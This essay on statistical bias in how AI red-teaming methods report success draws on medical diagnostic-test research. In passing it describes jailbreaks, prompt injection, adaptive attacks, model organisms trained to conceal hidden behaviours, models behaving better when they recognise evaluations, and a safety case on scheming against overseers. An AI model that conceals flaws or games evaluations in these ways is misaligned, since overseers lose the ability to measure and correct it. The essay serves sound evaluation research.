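# Bias in how red-teaming methods report their own success

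## Red teaming and diagnostic tests: the terms needed

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. In AI, red teams mostly search, by hand or with software, for inputs that make a model behave in ways its developer does not want. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes red teaming similarly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats red teaming as a pillar of AI risk management but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

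A *red-teaming method* is a repeatable procedure, human or automated, for getting an AI model to show unwanted behaviour or for finding a hidden flaw in it. The *target model* is the model researchers try the method on. A paper that introduces a new method usually reports how often the method worked.

Suppose a paper reports that its red-teaming method succeeds 90% of the time. That figure depends partly on which models the researchers attacked. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a set of published attacks and in some cases could not reproduce the published success rates. One reason it gives is that the original target models were several years old and perhaps easier to break. The number of attempts matters too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that if a request has a 1% chance of getting through each time, and the attempts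 are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts and 98% after 400. The figure also depends on what counts as success. The MLCommons paper found that some studies count any response that is not an explicit refusal, some require a substantive attempt at an answer, and some require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. The researchers may also have tried thirty versions of the method and reported only the best one, and the 90% alone would not show this. Without knowing these things, a reader cannot tell what quantity the figure estimates, which statisticians call the *estimand*.

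### Attacks and audits

Some red-teaming methods are attacks. The attacker starts with something the model should refuse, such as a request for help with building a weapon, and tries to get the model to do it anyway. The usual example is jailbreaking, or writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The attacker knows in advance what would count as success.

Other methods are audits, in which the auditor starts without that knowledge and has to work out what, if anything, is wrong with a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising this. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and was further trained not to confess it. Researchers call a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw a *model organism*. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden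 behaviour, and a second model checked whether any were right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat as its only tool, and in 58.0% with the best of the extra tools.

A successful attack produces a response, and if that response is harmful, it proves that the model can produce harmful output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red teaming aims only at this kind of "existence proof", which requires one good example, not a rate. An audit, by contrast, produces a claim about the model, which can be false.

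### Goals, attempts, judges and the attack success rate

A *goal* is one harmful request or unwanted behaviour that the method targets, such as getting the model to explain how to set up a phishing website. An *attempt* is one try at a goal, consisting of one prompt and one response. Between attempts, the method may reword the request, encode it, add a suffix, change the model's sampling settings or repeat it unchanged. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success.

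The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of goals counted as achieved, given a stated number of attempts and a stated way of judging success. Chouldechova and colleagues consider the name misleading because it suggests the share of *attacks* that work. If ten goals are attempted a hundred times each, and nine of them yield exactly one success while the tenth yields none, the ASR is 90%, although only 9 of the 1,000 attempts (0.9%) succeeded. Maple and colleagues use the term differently. They divide the number of violating responses by the number of all responses to attack prompts, which would give 0.9% for the same experiment.

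### The diagnostic accuracy study

Medicine has long dealt with similar figures, since a new blood test or scan also comes with a claim about how often it is right. A study that checks this claim is called a *diagnostic accuracy study*. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes how researchers give a group of people the test under investigation (the *index test*) and compare its results with those of an established test. The *target condition* is what the index test is meant to detect. The *reference standard*, called the gold standard in older papers, is the best available way to establish whether the condition is present, independent of the index test. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives an example in which the index test is whether a patient can fully straighten an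 injured arm, the target condition is a broken elbow, and the reference standard is an X-ray.

Every patient then falls into one of four cells. Here are invented counts for 1,000 patients:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Test negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns show two properties of the test. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. The bottom row gives the *prevalence*, the share of the whole group that has the condition, which is 10%.

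A doctor with a test result in hand needs the rows. The *positive predictive value* is the probability that someone with a positive result has the condition: 90 out of 270, or 33%. The *negative predictive value* is the probability that someone with a negative result does not have it: 720 out of 730, or nearly 99%. So a test can catch 90% of the sick and still be wrong about two in every three people it flags. (A "test" that told everybody they were well would be right for 900 of the 1,000, which is why Kohn and colleagues have no use for overall accuracy as a measure.)

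The *likelihood ratio*, which connects the columns to the rows, is the probability of a given result in someone with the condition divided by the probability of the same result in someone without it. For a positive result it is 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5, and for a negative one 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9, so a positive result raises them to 4.5 to 9, or 1 to 2, which is the 33% probability found in the first row. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so a result with that ratio gives no evidence about the condition, however often it occurs.

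Predictive values depend on the prevalence, which researchers can set without meaning to. Suppose they recruit 500 people known to have the condition and 500 known not to. The same test now gives 450 true positives and 100 false ones, and the positive predictive value rises from 33% to 82%. Kohn and colleagues describe a published study with this problem. It compared 63 patients who had a spinal abscess with 126 who had spine pain but no abscess. Five patients with an abscess and one without had a classic trio of symptoms, which led to a reported predictive value of 5/6, or 83%. That would hold in an emergency department only if a third of similar patients with spine pain had an abscess. Testing an audit on equal numbers of flawed and sound models creates the same problem.

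### The same parts in red teaming

In red teaming, the method tests the model, and within that test, the judge tests each response. Either test can go wrong even if the other does not.

| Diagnostic study | The method as a test of the model | The judge as a test of each response |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Target model | One response |
| Target condition | A flaw in the model | The response really achieves the goal |
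| Index test | Red-teaming method | Judge |
| Reference standard | Knowledge of the flaw from another source, for instance from having trained it in | Labels from careful human readers |
| Sensitivity | Share of flawed models that the method flags | Share of real successes that the judge accepts |
| Specificity | Share of sound models that the method leaves unflagged | Share of real failures that the judge rejects |
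| Prevalence | Share of flawed models among those the method will meet | Share of real successes among all responses |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged models that are flawed | Share of accepted responses that are real successes |

The judge is the easier of the two to think about because it closely resembles a medical test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define sensitivity and specificity for an AI judge as a medical textbook would, with human judgement as the truth. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an incident in which testing software reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. When people read the responses, most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the judge had matched. The paper assumes that simple pattern-matching judges of this kind have a sensitivity of roughly 90% and a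 specificity of roughly 70%. If 5% of responses are real successes, the positive predictive value is about 14%, so about six of every seven reported jailbreaks are spurious.

The same error rates also inflate the reported success rate, which combines the real successes that the judge accepts with the failures that it accepts by mistake. If the true rate is 5%, the reported rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.30 × 95%, or 33%. Lee and colleagues show that a judge with these error rates overstates success when the true rate is below 75% and understates it when the true rate is above 75%. A poor judge therefore overstates a method's success most when the target model is well defended.

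The reference standard at this level is a human reader, but human readers are imperfect too. When Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 responses, reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict but only 0.54 and 0.63 for the two component questions, whether the response treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave real help with it. One person labelled the rest of the 859 responses. Readers must also decide how to count partial successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) starts from human labels of "failed", "partially successful" and "successful", and counts the partial ones as successes. This is defensible, but counting them as failures would give a lower success rate.

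When a red-teaming method is treated as a test of the model, its sensitivity is the share of flawed models it detects. An ASR is a share of goals, often on a handful of models, so a 90% ASR does not mean a sensitivity of 90%. With one attempt per goal, the closest medical counterpart of the ASR is the share of patients who test positive. That share is 27% in the table of patients, and by itself it measures neither the prevalence of the condition nor the quality of the test.

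Interpreting a method's result also requires knowing how the method performs on acceptable models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, a failure multiplies them by only 1.5. If both are 90%, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result provides no information. Measuring the first rate requires what Kaur calls a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. The second rate is harder to measure because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable. In AuditBench, every model had a planted behaviour and the agent was instructed to look for one, so the 58.0% is a sensitivity, and the benchmark has no matching specificity.

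How much this matters for attacks depends on the condition being tested for. One verified success is enough to show that a model can produce a harmful answer at all, and the only false positives are the judge's mistakes. But if the condition is being more dangerous than a model the developer would willingly release, a success is weak evidence until someone has tried the same method on a model that meets that standard.

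### Two faults that medicine found first

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein published a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on why promising diagnostic tests often proved worthless in practice. They traced much of the problem to how researchers had chosen patients and checked the results. Medical researchers later turned warnings like theirs into STARD, a checklist for authors, and QUADAS, a tool for readers.

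*Spectrum bias* is error that arises when a method is tested on easier or more clear-cut cases than those it will be used on. The 1978 paper never used the phrase, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) note in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. They imagine researchers trying out a pregnancy test at an antenatal clinic, where nearly everyone is either plainly pregnant or a companion who is very probably not. The test therefore looks better than it would among women in the first weeks of pregnancy. An audit that has been tested only on blatant flaws looks better than it would on subtle ones for the same reason.

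*Verification bias* is error that arises when a method's own result determines which cases researchers check against the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues cite a study of appendicitis in 1,366 children who had all had their appendix removed. Pain in the lower right abdomen seemed to be 96% sensitive and only 5% specific, largely because children without that pain seldom had surgery and so seldom entered the study. The same bias occurs in red teaming when a team investigates only the models its audit has flagged, and so never learns how many flawed models the audit passed.

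## Stating what the result is meant to show

Whether spectrum bias and verification bias matter depends on what a result is meant to show. Suppose a team wants only to show that somebody can get a particular model to explain how to build a weapon. One real explanation is enough, even if the model was an easy target or the team checked only the most promising responses. But the same biases would undermine a claim that the team's method beats an older one, or that a model which withstands the method is safe.

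Papers often use a single success rate to support all three of these claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a 90% ASR contributes |
|---|---|---|
| This model can be made to fail | One verified failure that other people can reproduce | Nothing beyond the first success |
| This method works better than that one | A rate for each method, both estimating the same quantity and both validly measured | One side of the comparison |
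| This method tells flawed models from sound ones | Results on models known to be flawed and on models known to be sound | At most, part of the first half |

Medical researchers have long distinguished between such claims. Sackett and Haynes (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, argue that each question about a diagnostic test needs its own study design. They illustrate this with studies of a blood test that measures the hormone BNP as a sign that the heart's main pumping chamber is working badly. Researchers at a British hospital found large differences in a BNP precursor between healthy people and patients, with no overlap. A Belgian group then found a cut-off that separated healthy people well from patients with severe disease. But when a third group tested 126 people whose family doctors suspected heart failure, about a third of whom had it, the test looked far less promising,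 and the researchers concluded that routine use was unlikely to improve diagnosis. The earlier studies had addressed an easier question, whether very sick people differ from healthy ones.

### Showing that a model can fail

A claim that a model can fail in a particular way needs no denominator, because it holds whether the team needed ten attempts or ten thousand. The team does have to show that the response is real and that others can reproduce it, which means publishing or privately disclosing the exact model version, settings and prompt. If the failure appears only once in every 200 repetitions, the team should report that too, so that nobody trying to reproduce it stops after 20.

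Kaur puts this in terms of the odds that the model can produce the output under some procedure rather than under none. If the procedure would wrongly yield a reproduced finding from an incapable model 1% of the time, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds of capability by up to 100. A clean result, in which the method finds nothing, hardly changes these odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely will usually not produce it in a test either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that finding no risk does not imply that the risk is low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

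A single failure proves that a model can fail, but it does not establish how often, and it can even be evidence that the model fails less often than feared. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces exactly one harmful response. If the question is whether the model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, we would expect about five harmful responses at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. Observing only one multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly seven.

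### Comparing two methods

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new jailbreak has an ASR of 65% on some model, against 40% for an existing one. The team could make three claims from these figures. The first is that the new method succeeded more often in this experiment, a description nobody need dispute. The second is that it would also succeed more often on other goals of the same kind, which is an inference. The third is that it is the better method, a judgement that depends on whether success rate is the right way to compare methods.

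The paper draws an analogy to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. If the researchers had instead compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, adding patients would have shrunk the margin of error but not fixed the comparison, because the two figures would estimate different things. The paper calls the missing requirement *conceptual coherence*, meaning that it must make sense to compare the two estimands (the quantities being estimated) before anyone compares the estimates. It regards this mistake as unlikely in medicine but common in red teaming, where researchers have compared success on any of several hundred tries with success on a single try.

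The other condition is *measurement validity*, which means that each ASR must validly measure its estimand. This condition fails if, for instance, the judge makes more mistakes on one method's outputs than on the other's. Together, the two conditions are sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

To make the estimand explicit, Chouldechova and colleagues define a *probabilistic threat model* with three components, written (*s*, *D*, *C*):

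- *s* is the success criterion. For any response to any harmful request, it gives 1 if the response really is the unwanted behaviour and 0 if not.
- *D* is the goal distribution, the whole range of harmful requests that the claim is about and how much weight each carries.
- *C* is the set of conditions: the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

In the simplest case, the estimand is the probability that a request drawn at random from *D* leads, under *C*, to a response that *s* counts as a success. Experiments can only estimate this, using a judge in place of *s* and a finite list of prompts in place of *D*. Specifying *D*, *C* and *s* shows where a comparison might fail. For example, one team may have tuned its attack on the requests it used for scoring while another scored on fresh ones, or one may have used a single template for every goal while another used a custom prompt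 for each. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. The paper likens this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

Running the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee that it measures the same thing both times. If a developer has trained a new version of its model on a benchmark, rerunning the benchmark no longer measures what it did before. Conversely, a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts for the two languages.

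Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a medical version with five parts: the population, the target condition, the index test, the accuracy measure and the way of handling *interfering events*, which are incidents that spoil a test or prevent a result. In their invented example, 40 people with lung cancer have a CT scan and 24 of them cough during it. Each way of handling the coughs addresses a different question and gives a different sensitivity. Sensitivity is 70% if the radiologist reads every scan regardless, 75% if the claim covers only people who do not cough, 90% if coughing counts as a positive result, and 30% if every cough counts as a wrong answer.

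Red teams have to decide whether to count tests that go wrong. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, 20 in each of 16 scenarios, looking for behaviour that could contribute to a loss of human control. The team discarded audits in which the judge thought the model had recognised the test, the set-up was invalid, the model never reached the decision point or there was too little evidence of what happened. The reported rate is the share of the remaining audits that scored at least 7 out of 10, meaning that the model attempted or carried out a clear violation. This is a sensible rate to report, and the report states explicitly that it measures propensity, not capability. But because the rate excludes the discarded audits, if one model recognises tests far more often than another, their rates come from rather different sets of situations.

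Refusals can cause the same confusion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that Fable 5 looked more robust against an attack that searches adaptively for a working prompt, but much of the difference came from the model declining to engage. When the attack used persuasion, the gap between models persisted among the prompts they answered, so the study treats it as a real difference in robustness. A report can reasonably measure success over all prompts or only over those the model engaged with, but a ranking has to use the same measure throughout.

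### Telling flawed models from sound ones

A developer who runs a red-teaming method on a new model usually wants to know whether the model is acceptable. As Kaur showed with invented rates, how well the result answers that question depends on how the method performs on acceptable models as well as on unsafe ones. Kaur calls the difference in performance between the two *discrimination* and argues that it, rather than attack success, determines how strong the result is as evidence.

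The argument starts from what Kaur calls the *evidential ceiling*: the largest factor by which one result could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise it. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the procedure elicits harm if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. If the team repeats the procedure *n* times independently and finds nothing, the evidence, in bits, is

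*n* × |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

One bit of evidence halves or doubles the odds. The fraction in the formula is already known as the negative likelihood ratio. *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* gives its medical definition as one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity. Here *q*₁ is the sensitivity of the procedure and 1 − *q*₀ is its specificity. When the procedure is repeated independently, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The invented test on 1,000 patients had a ratio of 0.125, so a negative result from it carries exactly three bits.

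Kaur's three invented pairs of rates can now go into the formula. Suppose that before testing the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable:

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Likelihood ratio of one clean campaign | Bits | Chance the model is unsafe after one clean campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% | 0.002% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 40% | 12% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

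A paper that tested only unsafe models would report 90% in every row. Five clean campaigns in the second row provide less evidence combined than one in the first. Successes are also weaker evidence in the second row, where each one multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.90/0.85, or 1.06, compared with 9 in the first row. A method with a much lower success rate can be more useful. One that succeeded against half of unsafe models and 1% of acceptable ones would multiply the odds by 50 when it succeeded, and would provide about one bit of evidence that the model is acceptable when it failed.

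#### When a clean benchmark is strong evidence

Kaur applies the same formula to a fixed list of prompts, with each prompt as one trial. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. One hypothesis is that the model has some elevated harm rate, and the other is that it has half that rate, since 50% is the most commonly claimed reduction in safety reports. The verbal labels below follow the rough scale for likelihood ratios in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*.

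| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Likelihood ratio, no harm in 520 | Decrease in the odds of elevated risk | Likelihood ratio, one harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | Large | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | Small | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | Minimal | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | Minimal | 1.95 |

A clean benchmark is therefore strong evidence about fairly common harms but almost no evidence about rare ones. At an elevated rate of 1%, 458 clean prompts are enough to divide the odds of elevated risk by ten. At 0.1% the same reduction takes 4,602 prompts, and at 0.01% it takes 46,049. Kaur also calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean result and a single harmful response are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence.

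How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts from even odds that a model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. Under Kaur's rule, the odds that the model is unsafe must then fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. A team with fewer clean prompts can still report an upper bound. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the team can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%.

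All of this assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in groups of near-paraphrases. If the 520 prompts came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction would leave the equivalent of about 274 independent prompts. The likelihood ratio in the top row would then be roughly 0.25, and "large" would become "small". For a human red-teamer or an adaptive program, the whole campaign is one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly inflate the evidence.

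The harm rates in the benchmark calculation are assumptions, like the invented campaign rates. A team can estimate *q*₁ on a positive control, but if the model under test recognises evaluations and behaves better during them, that estimate will be too high. If *q*₀ is unknown, Kaur suggests using an upper bound on it, which gives a lower bound on the evidence from a clean result.

#### What happens when researchers try sound models

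Some researchers have also run their methods on models meant to be free of the flaw. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this with *Bloom*, a tool that generates tests for a chosen behaviour. They used hidden instructions to give models ten unusual traits, then ran 50 test conversations with each altered model and 50 with the same model unaltered, and repeated the whole exercise three times. The altered model scored clearly higher for nine traits. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often. The tool may still have measured self-promotion correctly, because the unaltered model had the trait too. Without the comparison, a high score for the altered model would have looked like a tenth success.

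*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method that looks for unusual slants in a model's answers by comparing them with other models' answers. On a control topic where the researchers expected no slant, the method correctly found none in its target, DeepSeek-R1. They then treated each of the eight models as the target, and one version of the test flagged two unrelated ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4. Claude's p-value was about 0.00000004, which is good evidence that its answers differed from the others'. But they were only slightly more spread out, so the test raised a false alarm about the cause even though its result was statistically significant.

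Methods that compare two models can use a simpler control. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes a test in which the auditing agent receives two identical models, so any difference it reports is a false positive. This test measures specificity only in a very easy case, because a real pair of models will differ in many harmless ways.

Some who accept Kaur's question do not think it should be answered with a number. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their overseers. They too asked whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. But they declined to publish likelihood ratios, because the inputs were highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped,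 and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right ability and whether the results carried over to deployment. Instead, they graded the evidence in words, as moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment.

This is a fair objection to multiplying doubtful numbers, and it applies most strongly to safety cases, which combine many kinds of evidence. It is weaker against a paper about a single method, because researchers can run the method on sound models and count its false alarms. Even then, a likelihood ratio measured on planted flaws may not hold for other flaws.

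### How far the medical analogy holds

The diagnostic comparison has carried much of the argument so far, and there are three good reasons to distrust it.

An attacker who learns how a defence works will look for a way around it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the effect for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. It compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that nobody should regard a defence as robust if it has been tested only on static benchmarks.

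The reply is to make the attacker part of the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions, *C*, can specify what the attacker knows about the defence, how much effort is available and whether the attack may change in response. Kaur's unit of one campaign also allows for adaptation within the campaign. This makes the rate well defined, but it can still go out of date. A clean result covers only the attackers who tried, and no formula extends it to techniques invented later. A reproducible failure, by contrast, remains true of the version of the model in which it was found.

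Another difficulty is the lack of a fixed population of models. A hospital can recruit the next 200 patients with chest pain. A red team has perhaps a few dozen relevant models, many closely related, and the one it cares about may not exist yet. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 found that robustness moved in both directions between versions and varied by category of harm, and it recommends testing each version and category separately.

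Medicine does not have a fixed population either. Sackett and Haynes describe more than 2,000 patients with suspected appendicitis, some seen by family doctors and some on surgical wards. In primary care, tenderness in the lower right abdomen was a useful sign, with a positive likelihood ratio of 8 and a negative one of 0.2. On the wards both ratios were 1. Family doctors had referred the patients with tenderness, including the false positives, so specificity fell from 89% to 16% and the sign no longer separated patients who had appendicitis from those who did not. Medical researchers respond by naming the setting in which a result holds and repeating the study elsewhere. Red teams can do the same by naming the models and versions to which a claim applies. They usually cannot draw a random sample of future models, though, so a confidence interval calculated from many prompts on three models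 expresses uncertainty about those three models only. Extending the claim to other models requires an argument for why they should be similar.

The third objection is that people disagree about what counts as harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier jailbreaking study had classed as prohibited political activity under OpenAI's usage policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, clearly would not in two, and arguably would in the other seven. Several prompts asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, and a model can answer "yes" without producing any. For stereotyping or hate speech, people disagree about the harm itself, and better wording would not resolve that.

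A team can deal with part of this by writing down its success criterion before it starts, much as a diagnostic study has to specify its target condition. Judges' decisions can then be right or wrong by a definite standard. But a precise criterion can still be useless, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out with the example "the response contains the word 'hibiscus'". Whether a criterion captures harm is a question of values and policy, which no reference standard can settle in the way an X-ray shows whether an elbow is broken. If the team publishes the criterion and releases the responses where that is safe, readers who prefer a different criterion can at least use it to recount the successes.

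## Choosing the target models

Once a team has decided what its result should show, it has to choose which models to test the method on. An attack or audit works better on some models than on others, so the published success rate is an average that depends on which models the team chose.

Suppose an audit finds 90% of blatant flaws and 30% of subtle ones. If 80% of the flawed models in a study have blatant flaws, the audit scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%, or 78%. If only 20% do, the same audit scores 42%. A reader who does not know the mix cannot tell how much of the score is due to the quality of the audit and how much to the difficulty of the cases.

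This is called spectrum bias, though Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because tests naturally perform differently in different groups. The variation misleads people only when they apply a figure from one group to another.

### Why clear-cut cases inflate accuracy

Many medical conditions are matters of degree. Diabetes, for example, begins at a fasting glucose level of 7.0 mmol/L. A slightly inaccurate glucose test will rarely misclassify someone whose true level is 12, but it will often misclassify someone at 7.1 or 6.9. The test's error rate therefore depends on how many of the people in the study are near the cut-off.

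A study that recruits patients from a specialist clinic and controls from healthy volunteers has hardly anyone near the cut-off. Pavlou and colleagues describe such groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The very sick patients raise the test's apparent sensitivity, and the very healthy controls raise its apparent specificity.

Usher-Smith and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. Another report, from the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with cold symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection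 according to the first report and 50% according to the second. The doctor used the correct prevalence both times, so adjusting for prevalence does not remove spectrum bias.

When testing an audit, the choice of sound models matters as well as the choice of flawed ones. If the sound models have no quirks, the audit's false positive rate will look lower than it is in practice, where some sound models have harmless quirks that the audit may mistake for flaws.

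### How large the effect is in medicine

Medical researchers have estimated the size of the effect by collecting many studies of diagnostic tests and comparing those that recruited clear-cut cases with those that did not. They use the *diagnostic odds ratio*, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the condition divided by the odds in people without it. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, these odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is 9 / 0.25, or 36. A useless test has a ratio of 1. A *relative* diagnostic odds ratio of 3 for some design fault means that studies with that fault report diagnostic odds ratios three times as high, on average, as studies without it.

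An analysis of 184 studies, which Pavlou and colleagues cite, found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5) for studies that recruited sick people and controls separately. A later analysis of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, none of which were in the earlier analysis, found a ratio of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. For the test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, multiplying the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9 while holding sensitivity fixed would raise the apparent specificity to 95%. The test would then seem to raise false alarms for 5% of healthy people when the real figure was 20%.

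But the 4.9 is very uncertain. Only five of the 487 studies had this design, and the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so the estimate alone is compatible with enormous inflation, none, or a modest effect in the opposite direction. The five studies came from two meta-analyses that had different results. Inflation was severe for a laboratory test for one type of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

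The same analysis has firmer results for less extreme kinds of selection. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in sequence had diagnostic odds ratios 1.5 times as high as those that did (interval 1.0 to 2.1). This is probably closer to what happens when a red team uses whichever models are at hand. Selection can also make a test look worse. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had already referred them for the test had ratios half as high.

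A third analysis, of 705 studies, found no statistically significant effect of recruiting cases and controls separately. According to that analysis, the direction and size of such biases are hard to predict. The interval of 2.0 to 4.5 in the earliest analysis is also probably too narrow, because the statistical model assumed that a design fault has the same effect everywhere. The medical evidence gives good reason to suspect inflation when a study uses extreme cases, but it does not provide a correction factor for red-teaming results.

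### Attacks on old or weakly protected models

Researchers often have practical reasons for testing an attack on a model with weak safeguards. Some attacks calculate their prompts from the model's internal parameters, so they can only be developed on *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 34 jailbreaks, six of which need this kind of access. Providers of closed models may also forbid adversarial testing in their terms of service, which is one reason Maple and colleagues left those models out of their benchmark. They reviewed earlier benchmarks and found that researchers generally chose targets for convenience, by precedent or to suit a particular experiment, without an explicit sampling rule.

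Many of the models researchers evaluate are also old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the work appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications evaluated models at least a year old. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) measured capability instead, using an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. The median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best publicly available model at the time of evaluation. Among papers that gave an evaluation date, the gap was 3.52 points, so the larger figure may partly reflect uncertainty about dates.

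Neither survey is about red teaming. The survey of model age also covers mostly journal articles, which take longer to appear than preprints, and much jailbreak research comes out as preprints. The lag in jailbreak papers is therefore probably shorter, but nobody seems to have measured it.

#### Whether the published rates hold up

Published success rates seem fairly reproducible on the models that the original researchers used. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that turns a jailbreak paper into working code. They reproduced 30 attacks, matching each paper's model, settings and judge as closely as they could. The reproduced rates averaged 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual rates differed by an average of 5.7 points in either direction, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

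The near-zero average is a little too favourable to the original papers. When a reproduction fell more than ten points short, the system tried again to fix the code and kept the new version if it scored at least as well. It did not do this when a reproduction scored too high. Even so, the results suggest that most published rates are roughly right for the model tested, though it is harder to tell what those rates imply about other models.

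#### Whether they carry over to other models

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 published attacks against 12 Llama and GPT models, using the same 60 harmful questions and the same judge. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But small models sometimes appeared safer than large ones because they could not follow the attack's complicated instructions and produced nothing useful to an attacker.

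Maple and colleagues found the opposite pattern for size, though with different attacks and a broader definition of failure. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for plain harmful requests to 18.7% under attack, an increase of 7.6 points. The average increase was about 21 points for the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it was roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Researchers who tested only the small models would have concluded that the attacks work well, but they might have concluded that the attacks don't work at all if they had tested only the large ones. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that eight models are too few to establish that size is the cause.

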